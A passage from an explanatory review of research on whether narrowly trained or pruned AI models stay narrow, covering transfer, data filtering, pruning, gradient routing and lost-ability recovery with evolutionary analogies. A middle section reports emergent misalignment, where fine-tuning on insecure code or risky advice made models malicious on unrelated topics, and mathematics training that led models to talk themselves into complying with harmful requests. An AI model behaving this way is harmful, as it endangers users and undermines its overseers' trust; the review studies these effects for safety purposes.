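Supervised fine-tuning has a poor record of improving ability outside the training domain, partly because of how researchers tested it. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, they found the usual large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. They then continued for eight passes. On many tests outside mathematics, scores fell at first, recovered and ended above their starting level. Programming scores rose from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent, graduate-level science from 44.1 to 63.3 and instruction-following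 from 64.2 to 68.9.

Some of the yeast populations did the opposite, improving in other environments at first and declining later, so a test at a single point in time can misleadingly show either a gain or a loss.

The two methods also used different amounts of data. In Hou and colleagues' set-up, reinforcement learning generated eight attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning normally used one correct solution and transferred less well to other kinds of reasoning. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, supervised fine-tuning transferred almost as well. Adding some 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers brought it level with reinforcement learning, perhaps because many contained useful steps. The best mixture, with a tenth of its solutions from a larger model, did better than reinforcement learning.

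Hou and colleagues think the variety of solution methods explains this. They had a language model label the method used in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used them more often on questions outside mathematics.

The size of the transfer in this study is less certain than the comparison between methods. Reinforcement learning raised the average on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, but about four fifths of that gain came from three tests on which the original model had scored very low. One of the three is MMLU-Pro, so some of the improvement probably came from giving readable answers.

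The choice of model can even reverse the result. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems to train a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models. Reinforcement learning improved both at mathematics, but on many other tests one model improved while the other declined. Supervised fine-tuning made Gemma worse on every test outside mathematics. The comparison isn't quite even, because the Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions and so had more existing ability to lose, and because a Qwen model had written the worked solutions. Still, the results show that the training data alone isn't enough to predict transfer.

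### Which domains gain from outside training

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, took 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen2.5 on each domain and another on all six, then tested every copy on all the domains. They found very similar patterns in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

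Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved after training on other domains, but performance in logic, program prediction and tables improved very little without direct training. Training on other domains also helped much more on easy mathematics and programming tests than on hard ones.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. Qwen had already seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice in reasoning could bring that knowledge out. It had seen far fewer logic puzzles of the kind they used.

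Other experiments fit this explanation. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about 20 percentage points on a mathematics test whichever of four domains it trained on, while its skill at logic and puzzles depended mainly on training in those domains. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests improves mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics. If the training topic makes so little difference to mathematics scores, the gains probably don't come from learning much new mathematics.

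A model that reasons well in one domain can still do badly in another. Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on all six domains, with two models trained on mathematics problems. On a logic puzzle that involves working out who lives in which house, the six-domain model, which had trained on such puzzles, scored 39.4, and the mathematics models scored 1.0 and 0.6. Training on other domains also seems to help little with writing database queries. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates the minimum accuracy that a trained model should achieve in other domains. This guaranteed minimum rose for nine of twelve pairs of domains, but it stayed below 13 per cent for database queries when the model had trained on something else.

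Narrowing the training data within one domain can also reduce ability in others. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues replaced a mixture of easy and hard mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, scores on two competition-level tests rose by about six points, but the score on a basic programming test fell from 82.3 to 73.1. Training on all six domains usually matched or beat training on the target domain alone, so these domains apparently competed little for capacity.

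### Networks that start from nothing

All these models were trained on a wide range of text before their narrow training, so researchers have to start with an untrained network to find out what abilities a narrow system could transfer to a new domain.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) first trained networks to predict patterns made by cellular automata, which are grids of cells that keep changing according to their neighbours. These patterns contain no words. The networks then trained on ordinary text. A network with 400 million parameters ended with 8.6 per cent lower perplexity (uncertainty about the next token) than one trained only on text, and for a network with 3 billion parameters the improvement was 5.8 per cent. Surprisingly, the patterns were better preparation than the same amount of additional text.

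*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) tested whether training a network on artificial languages helps it learn English later, and found that this depends on the kind of pattern in the language. Strings of brackets, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, helped, but strings whose second half copies the first did not help at all. Brackets may help because sentences also contain parts that depend on something much earlier. The best results came after only 500 to 1,000 training steps on brackets, and training well beyond that made later language learning worse.

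There is less evidence about game records, because the main experiments with games start from a pretrained model. *Play to Generalize* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter text-and-image model to play simple arcade games such as Snake, and the model improved on illustrated mathematics problems and on questions from many academic subjects. *SPIRAL* (2025) had language models play competitive games against themselves and looked for the same habits of reasoning in their mathematics. The habit of working through possible cases one by one carried over almost completely, appearing in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of mathematics problems. The models calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of mathematics problems, since few of the problems called for it.

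The evidence so far suggests that a specialist trained from scratch learns a new domain slightly faster but has no ability there beforehand. In these experiments, the networks trained on cellular patterns had a head start, but they still needed billions of tokens of text. That head start is too small to count as hidden general ability, and it doesn't show that a chess engine, for example, is close to learning English.

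### Narrow training that changes conduct

Another kind of transfer affects a model's behavior rather than its abilities. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a model that learns to give bad advice on one topic and then becomes malicious on unrelated ones, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write programs with security holes also became harmful in ordinary conversation, as Giordani (2025) recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. In a control experiment, they trained models on the same programs but had the user ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. Those models did not become harmful. Since the code was identical, the difference must have come from what the request implied about the assistant's intentions.

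Soligo and colleagues found that training leads a network to behave badly in every domain much more easily than in only one, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). The general behaviour was more efficient and more stable, although a network could in principle learn to behave badly in one domain and stay decent everywhere else.

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a model on risky financial advice with 29 different learning schedules. None produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They tested only one model and one dataset, so other methods might still find a narrow solution.

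Giordani argues that fine-tuning wears away the models' earlier safety training and teaches them nothing new. In one test, the insecure-code model assigned a violent reply about the same probability as the original model had before any safety training. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this view: even fine-tuning on the most popular answers from a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, though the least popular answers caused more. But the erosion of safety training can't explain why emergent misalignment also occurs in models that never had any.

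The mathematics training that improved Ren and colleagues' models in many domains also made them more willing to answer harmful requests. Before training, 6.3 per cent of a model's responses showed signs that it was reasoning its way into complying, for example by deciding that the purpose was educational. After training, the figure was 67.3 per cent. When the researchers trained on the same worked solutions without the long reasoning, it was 31.0 per cent.

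These findings show that training on a narrow set of examples doesn't guarantee a narrow change, because it may be easier to adjust something that all of a network's answers share than to learn an exception for one topic. Proposals that rely on narrowness have to allow for this when the narrow system is an adapted general model. The findings are not evidence that skills spread from one domain to another, since a model that becomes malicious on every topic has not learned chemistry or programming in the process.

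### Why benchmark scores rise together

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten tests and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used 19 models and five tests and attributes 90 per cent to one factor. It also cites a study of 591 models that found 66 per cent. These figures look like strong evidence that abilities can't be separated.

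Correlations between test scores across models are much weaker evidence than experiments with a single model, because something else may raise all the scores at once. Developers who can afford a larger model usually also give it more data on every subject. If two scores each have a correlation of 0.85 with model size, and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other will be 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, even if training on either skill never affects the other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two studies in which the average correlation between tests was 0.56 and 0.73. In one analysis it describes, the main factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

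The correlations also depend on which models are sampled. Nearly all of these are general language models whose developers wanted them to be good at everything. A sample that included chess engines and weather models would produce much lower correlations.

Some abilities vary separately even among language models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that describing the benchmark scores of 77 models required a few factors. One reflected general ability, another mathematics and coding, and a third mainly programming. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and MMLU-Pro, although some of its correlations rest on very few models. Benchmark correlations can help predict how the next general model will score, but they can't show whether a developer could build a system with one ability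 and not another.

### What separates gains from losses

The clearest condition for a gain in another domain is that the model already has some ability there. That would explain why almost any training in reasoning improved Qwen's mathematics, while it had to train on puzzles that were rare in its pretraining to get better at them.

The two domains also have to reward similar strategies. Cheng, Huang and colleagues model reinforcement learning as a choice between strategies the model can already use. Suppose a model approaches a certain kind of problem with strategy A half the time, B 30 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent. If training on related problems favours A and B equally, it eventually eliminates C and keeps the other two in their old proportions. On a new problem that only B can solve, the chance of choosing correctly rises from 0.3 to

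0.3 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.375

On a problem that only C can solve, it falls from 0.2 to zero, so the same training that helps with one problem causes complete failure on another.

Real models show some of this concentration. After training on mathematics, Qwen used an average of 2.66 different approaches per question in repeated attempts, down from 3.24. But 12.7 per cent of its answers used an approach that the original model had not used in 16 attempts, so training also led it to use approaches that had been rare or perhaps absent.

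Small models are more likely to lose ability in other domains when trained on one. When Ren and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to four sizes of Qwen, the one with 14 billion parameters improved broadly, while the one with 1.7 billion gained little or got worse, and mostly copied the length of the worked solutions. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on data about human behaviour. Six became significantly worse at school mathematics; the smallest lost 25 percentage points and one with 14 billion parameters lost 12. Their scores on language and cognitive tests, which are closer to the training data, hardly changed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also finds that larger models lose less when fine-tuned on school mathematics, but at a high enough divergence every model it tested became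 much less helpful.

The quality of the examples can reverse the effect of training on the same model. Ren and colleagues replaced their worked solutions with short human-written ones to the same problems, some of which skipped steps. The programming score then fell from 37.5 to 20.4 per cent, and even mathematics got slightly worse. Training on solutions to a simple number game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, raised the score on a standard mathematics test from 77.8 to 91.5 per cent. It also improved programming and science, apparently because the solutions demonstrated how to try something, check it and go back. Instruction-following still declined a little. Excessive training can also lower scores in almost every domain, including mathematics, as it did with a high learning rate that never decreased and 16 passes through the data.

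A general model adapted to one job often meets the conditions for keeping or gaining other abilities, especially if it is large and trained on good data. Its developers should expect it to remain broad unless tests show otherwise. A specialist trained from scratch has no other skills for training to bring out, so these findings give much less reason to expect it to broaden while it trains on only one domain.

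## Building a narrow system on purpose

A general model adapted to one job tends to keep its other abilities, so a developer who wants a narrow system has to make it narrow deliberately. The developer can limit what the system learns, by training it only on its specialty or by leaving chosen subjects out of broad data, or can start from a general model and remove part of it. The first approach is difficult if the specialty depends on skills outside it, and the second is difficult if skills inside a network overlap too much to separate.

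### Skills that depend on other skills

The most direct method is to train a network from scratch only on its specialty. AlphaFold shows that this can work very well. Michaud and colleagues looked for a case where it fails and found one in an artificial puzzle about parity, which is whether a list of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s.

Each input begins with a few control bits, followed by a longer row of task bits. Each control bit corresponds to a puzzle with its own fixed positions in the row, which the network has to learn from examples. If only one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of the bits at that puzzle's positions, which is 1 if they contain an odd number of 1s and 0 if the number is even. If several control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all their positions together.

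Suppose the task bits are 1 0 1 1 1 0, puzzle A uses positions 1 and 4, and puzzle B uses positions 2 and 5. Puzzle A's positions hold two 1s, so its answer is 0. Puzzle B's positions hold one 1, so its answer is 1. The composite puzzle uses all four positions, which hold three 1s, so its answer is 1. A shortcut is to take the parity of the answers to A and B, 0 and 1, which is also 1. This works for any input, because the parity of a list is the parity of its parts' parities.

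The main experiment used 64 task bits and four simple puzzles with four positions each, so the composite puzzle depended on 16. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite puzzle learned it within two billion examples. When they added the four simple puzzles to the training, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite one, typically within 200 million examples.

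The simple puzzles help because a long parity is extremely hard to learn directly. There are about 5 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, and a network that has found 15 of the 16 is still right only half the time, since the last bit can reverse the answer. Gradient descent therefore has almost no slope to follow. There are only about 635,000 ways to choose four positions. Michaud and colleagues think that the first hidden layer learns the four simple answers and the second combines them, so the network solves a parity of four bits instead of learning the 16-bit one directly.

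Results from networks with a single hidden layer support this explanation. These networks have no second hidden layer to do the combining, and they learned much more slowly, with 19 of 40 succeeding. They still did better than the networks trained on the composite puzzle alone, so this explanation cannot account for all of the benefit of broader training.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and don't know whether real tasks have effects this strong. They also point out that in many domains, developers can train a good specialist on data from the domain alone. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need the broad body of text that language models learn from.

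The parity networks also needed only a limited kind of breadth, which was practice on the parts of the target task. Similarly, the program functions that survived in Avida were the ones that EQU was built from. A developer could in principle teach a specialist the prerequisites for its task and leave out everything else. That is easy when the prerequisites are known, as in arithmetic, but much harder for a system that reads medical papers, because nobody has a list of what a reader must already know to follow them.

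In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) needed a program that would take little compute to mark the medical tokens in a text. A general model with 395 million parameters scored 0.794 on F1, which combines the share of medical tokens a program finds with the share of its marks that are correct (1 is perfect). Their purpose-built model, with 224 million parameters, scored 0.856. This is a fair example of a small purpose-built model beating a larger general one, but it gives little evidence about the effect of narrow data. Replacing half of the general training text with medical papers raised the score by only 0.004, and nearly all the rest of the gain came from a different design and from making their own model larger.

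### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A developer can also train a model on broad data with one subject removed. The result is a general model with a gap in its knowledge. It isn't narrow in the ordinary sense, but it is close to what Bounded AI and STEM AI call for.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to keep out knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter used a list of key terms taken from about 24,000 documents on the subject and removed any training document containing at least two of them. This removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. A milder version sent the suspect documents from the final training stage to a small classifier,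 which cleared roughly half of them for use. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total computation.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. The test is easy to game because always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a second version in which the model judged each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

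The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though not as badly as models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training. Scores for common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology did not appear to decline overall. But the models were weak compared with current ones, and standard tests could miss some effects of removing so many documents.

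Filtering whole documents is crude because a useful document may contain a few unwanted sentences. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from stray phrases in documents that were otherwise in English. They therefore filtered individual tokens. They aimed to remove medical knowledge but keep biology, a demanding test because the two subjects are closely related.

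The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict. The largest such model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. On two medical licensing and entrance exams, the filtered models scored close to chance, and one of them described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Their biology scores fell slightly, but those in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably change.

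The effect grew with model size. Filtered models still get better at predicting medical text as they grow, but more slowly than unfiltered models do, so they fall further behind. This is encouraging, since one might expect a larger model to learn more from whatever medical text slips through the filter.

Ignorance of medicine also didn't make the models harder to control in that area. After the same training in refusing health questions, models trained with placeholders refused such questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of other requests. Rathi and Radford suspect this is because a model can easily distinguish material it has trained on from material it hasn't. But the filtered models were much worse at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer could not expect them to answer questions on one branch and refuse those on another.

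Filtering has two limitations that matter for the safety proposals. The first is that it removes facts but not the ability to use them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore regain much of what the filter removed, without further training. Whether the model stays confined then depends on what the rest of the composite system lets it look up.

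The second is that the subject has to be fairly separate from everything else. Other researchers had filtered toxic language out of training data, which sometimes made models less safe. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that need no precise knowledge. If so, filtering would be a poor way to build Hubinger's STEM AI, which must know nothing about people. Almost every web page reveals something about what people want or believe, so removing 9 per cent of the documents would be far from enough. The developer would have to assemble a training set from permitted subjects instead, and would again face the problem of prerequisites.

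### Distillation and pruning

A developer who already has a good general model may prefer to extract a specialist from it. With distillation, the developer can train a small "student" model to imitate the large "teacher" model only on inputs from the specialty. This limits what the student learns, but not perfectly. If the teacher is shown a handwritten 4 and gives a 3 per cent probability to 9, for instance, the student learns a little about the shape of a 9 even if it is never shown one. In pruning, the developer deletes parts of the general network and retrains what is left.

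Michaud and colleagues compared the two. To decide which neurons to delete, they measured how much the loss L on the target task changes when a neuron is missing:

score = |L(with the neuron) − L(without it)|

They then deleted the neurons with the lowest scores. In a large network it takes too long to switch off every neuron in turn, so they estimated the score from the slope of the loss as

score ≈ |Σ θᵢ × ∂L/∂θᵢ|

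where the sum runs over the neuron's weights θᵢ. The estimate treats the loss as a straight line between the neuron's present weights and zero, and it agreed only moderately well with the true scores.

The first comparison used handwritten digits. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and recognized all ten digits with 98.7 per cent accuracy. The goal was a much smaller network that recognized even digits with 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning and retraining reached this accuracy with fewer neurons and fewer examples than either distillation or training from scratch. Only the pruned networks could reliably reach it with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

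In the second comparison, Michaud and colleagues specialized Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters, to predict Python code. For a given model size and amount of new data, pruning again did better than training a small model from scratch or distilling one from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The pruned model had a large advantage because it benefited from Llama's original training data, which the comparison did not count. The result is therefore useful mainly to someone who already has a general model. Michaud and colleagues also call it tentative because they did not tune the training settings separately for each model size.

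After a moderate amount of retraining on Python, a model that had lost random parts did about as well as one that had lost the parts with the lowest scores. So pruning did not work by identifying and keeping the "Python neurons". The network seems to have had enough spare capacity, or to have changed quickly enough during retraining, that almost any large piece of it was a good starting point.

This leaves open whether pruning made the model narrow. Michaud and colleagues did not test the pruned digit networks or language models on anything outside the target task, and they acknowledge that doing so would have made the study more complete. Nobody knows whether the Python model also lost its knowledge of Roman history. It may have been a specialist or just a smaller, somewhat damaged generalist.

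They did test this in the toy parity networks, where plain pruning often left some of the unwanted skill recoverable. A penalty on the weights worked better. Before pruning, they trained the network further on the wanted puzzle and added to the loss a multiple of

R = Σ √(Σ θᵢ²)

The inner sum runs over the weights of one neuron and the outer sum over all neurons. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to R, and one with weights 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5. This penalty pushes a neuron towards zero equally hard however small it gets, whereas ordinary weight decay weakens as the weights shrink. Neurons that the wanted puzzle doesn't need therefore tend to end up at zero. After this treatment, Michaud and colleagues could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

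The same penalty helped less in the language model. It allowed more neurons to be deleted before the loss rose sharply, but it made the model slightly worse at Python, and pruning and retraining without it was more efficient. A developer who cared only about how well the finished model writes Python would skip the penalty, even though it made the toy networks narrow.

Michaud and colleagues think that how well developers can extract specialists from a general model depends on what makes the model general. If its breadth comes from many separate mechanisms, each for its own kind of task, a developer should be able to copy only the relevant ones. If it comes from a single method that the network applies to everything, it could be hard to make a specialist as strong as the general model.

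### Neurons with one main job

Research from late 2026 seems at first to favour the more convenient answer. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, had long believed that single neurons respond to unrelated concepts. Their best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. If that is right, deleting a neuron damages several unrelated skills.

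Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish that view and now rejects it. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these cases have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of a single job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither string.

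Cammarata stresses that the percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored, and on what counts as one job. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch.

Other measurements support at least part of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's computation about as compactly as the artificial "features" that researchers usually extract with a second network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. When they silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in its experts at each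 step, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though some did have several.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 per cent of the time.

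This should make it easier to understand what a deletion would do, but a neuron with a single function can still be used in many subjects. In one of Shone and Dunlap's examples, a neuron in a Llama model makes the word "John" more likely, both when the model is naming John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is naming the writer of the fourth Gospel. Although the neuron's function is clear, deleting it to remove knowledge of hacking would also damage the model's knowledge of the Bible.

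Facts also depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. The number of neurons involved also grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times as high.

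These findings are compatible with the success of random pruning. Much of what a model needs for Python is probably not specific to Python, such as keeping track of names or noticing that a bracket is still open. Llama-3.2-1B is also small, and small models use a larger share of their neurons for each token, which leaves fewer neurons irrelevant to any one task. Michaud and colleagues' rough estimate of each neuron's importance may have missed some of the difference, and retraining may have erased the rest. A better test would use the newer descriptions of what neurons do to choose which ones to delete, then measure the skills that were supposed to disappear.

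For now, the clearest use of single-job neurons is to check whether other people's attempts to remove knowledge from a model worked. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that had supposedly unlearned facts about cyberattacks and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Steering knowledge into removable parts

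If a trained network doesn't keep its subjects separate, a developer can try to build in the separation during training. In 2024 Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which reserves part of a network for one subject by controlling which weights each training example can change. After training, the developer deletes that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original technique with a simpler and more effective version.

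Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. In each block of layers, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 hidden neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which relate tokens to one another. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained the whole network normally on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

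Unlike filtering, reserving weights can compensate for some labelling mistakes. Filters mislabel many documents. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it in full. With reserved weights, the network already handles biology mostly in those weights, so a missed article mostly changes them, and deleting them removes most of what the model learned from it.

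Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. The share that leaked was smaller in larger models, though the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

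On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than a filter that dropped all biology articles, and more than a stricter filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. It also kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did. However, the models learned everything else more slowly, which was equivalent to wasting about 5 per cent of the computation. Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. Their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they measured only how well the models predicted text.

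*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules in one network. It reports that one training run can replace many models trained separately on filtered data, and that the results stay close to those of real filtering as models grow. A company could then offer a hospital a model with medical knowledge but no cybersecurity knowledge, and offer a security firm the reverse, without training each from scratch.

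This method must be applied during initial training, so it doesn't help a developer who already has a general model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. The developer first finds the experts that hazardous text activates more than ordinary text does, adds copies of them to the network and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text changes only the copies and ordinary text changes only the original experts, while the router learns to send each kind of text to the corresponding experts. The original experts gradually lose the hazardous knowledge because nothing in their training refreshes it. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light round of conventional unlearning, since some of the knowledge remains in the layers that all experts share.

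In a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, deleting the added experts lowered the score on WMDP-Bio by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on MMLU, a general exam, by less than 3 points. Jin and colleagues got similar results with two other models, and report that less of the removed knowledge came back under later fine-tuning than with nine unlearning methods.

This model is much larger than any filtered from the start in these studies, so it is the best evidence that developers can separate a subject from a capable general model after the fact. But they still have to name the subject and collect text about it, which is feasible for a few dangerous fields. Turning a general model into a true specialist would require doing this for everything outside the specialty, including subjects nobody thought to list. Reserving the removable part for the specialty and discarding the rest wouldn't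 work either, because the reserved part relies on the rest of the network to process its input.

The developer can also easily reverse the deletion. Jin and colleagues intend the complete model for authorized users and the trimmed one for the public, and their procedure restores the deleted experts for later training before removing them again. The public version stays narrower only as long as the developer withholds the deleted experts.

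## Whether specialists regain lost abilities

Without a copy of the deleted experts, a developer has to train the missing skill into the network again. In both networks and organisms, the difficulty of regaining an ability depends largely on how much of it is left.

### A virus that regained its hosts

Andrews, Isaac and Duffy (2026), in *Narrowed host ranges do not constrain future host range expansion*, tested how long a narrowed host range lasts in Φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. Three lineages of the virus had spent up to 30 days, or about 150 generations, adapting to a bacterium only distantly related to their usual hosts. In each lineage, a mutation that improved growth on the new host had also removed the ability to infect at least one former host, and one lineage had lost the ability to infect two.

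Andrews and colleagues exposed large numbers of these viruses to the bacteria they could no longer infect, and every lineage produced rare variants that could infect them again. For one of the lost hosts, the viruses regained this ability only by reversing the original mutation. For the other, they sometimes reversed the mutation and sometimes acquired a different change to the same protein, which the virus uses to attach to a cell.

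The viruses also gained a host that their ancestor could not infect. They all did so through the same single mutation, without reversing the one that had narrowed their range. Every variant could still infect the bacterium its lineage had adapted to, though the test did not measure how well it grew there. In the lineage that had lost two hosts, variants selected on either host could infect both.

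A test can miss an ability that an organism still has, so the researchers used a second test on one of the lost hosts. They mixed the specialized viruses with that host in liquid and checked whether the viruses multiplied. They found no clear increase, so the viruses had probably lost the ability to grow on that host, although a more sensitive test might still detect a little growth.

Recovery was easy partly because a single mutation had caused each loss. Suppose one virus in a million carries any given mutation. Among ten billion viruses, about 10,000 then carry the one that restores a host. If recovery takes two particular mutations together, the expected number is

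10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01

so there is probably no such virus for selection to favour.

The longer a virus specializes, the more mutations it can build up. Some of these may come to depend on the mutation that narrowed the virus, so reversing that mutation would do harm. Andrews and colleagues accept that 150 generations may have been too few for this to happen. Even so, their specialists seemed to have fewer ways to broaden than the original virus had.

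The *E. coli* populations that stopped using ribose had lost DNA they needed for it, and no small mutation can rebuild a missing gene. In nature, bacteria can sometimes get around this by taking up genes from another species. *Adaptive radiations in natural populations of prokaryotes* (Vos, Padfield and colleagues, 2023) describes bacteria that gained entirely new ways of life in this way. The *E. coli* in Lenski's flasks had no other species to take genes from.

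### Specialization as a dead end

Laboratory experiments last decades at most. Many biologists have argued that over much longer periods, specialization is a dead end: specialists seldom become generalists again, and their lineages die out sooner or produce fewer new species. The first claim can be true even when the second is false. *Evolutionary ecology of specialisation* (Vamosi, Armbruster and Renner, 2014) discusses research in which butterflies and moths that specialize on certain plants often switched to other plants without broadening their diet, and formed new species faster than generalists did. As a group they are very successful, but they mostly remain specialists.

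There are good reasons to expect that some specialists cannot become generalists again. Vamosi and colleagues point out that a return to generalism should be rare if damaging mutations have destroyed the functions it needs. *Diversity of Phylogenetic Information According to the Locus and the Taxonomic Level* recounts that Futuyma and Moreno made much the same point about organisms with reduced or missing parts. Fossils lend some support to the claim that specialists go extinct early. Colles, Liow and Prinzing (2009) reviewed 16 studies in *Are specialists at risk under environmental change?*, and in 10 of them specialization appeared to shorten the time a species lasted.

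Two large studies of microbes reached different conclusions about whether specialists or generalists are more successful. In *Generalist species drive microbial dispersion and evolution*, Sriswasdi, Yang and Iwasaki (2017) sorted 61 environments, such as soil and the human gut, into 11 groups. They called a microbe a specialist if it lived in one group and a generalist if it lived in five or more. Generalists formed new species 19 times as fast as specialists and became specialists three times as often as the reverse. They also tended to have larger genomes, which fits the idea that specialists lose genes. Vos and colleagues take the result to mean that specialization makes it harder to adopt other ways of life.

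In *Niche breadth specialization impacts ecological and evolutionary adaptation following environmental change*, Gubry-Rangin, Aigle and colleagues (2024) studied soil archaea, single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria. They counted a type as a specialist if it lived within a narrow range of acidity. Specialists and generalists formed new species and died out at the same rates, but changes from generalist to specialist were six times as frequent as changes back.

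Neither study found that specialization was irreversible. Gubry-Rangin and colleagues reconstructed the ancestors of the archaea they studied, and every ancestor was more likely to have been a specialist than a generalist. If that is right, today's generalists descend from specialists, which is the opposite of what we would expect if specialization were an evolutionary dead end.

### How family trees give rates of change

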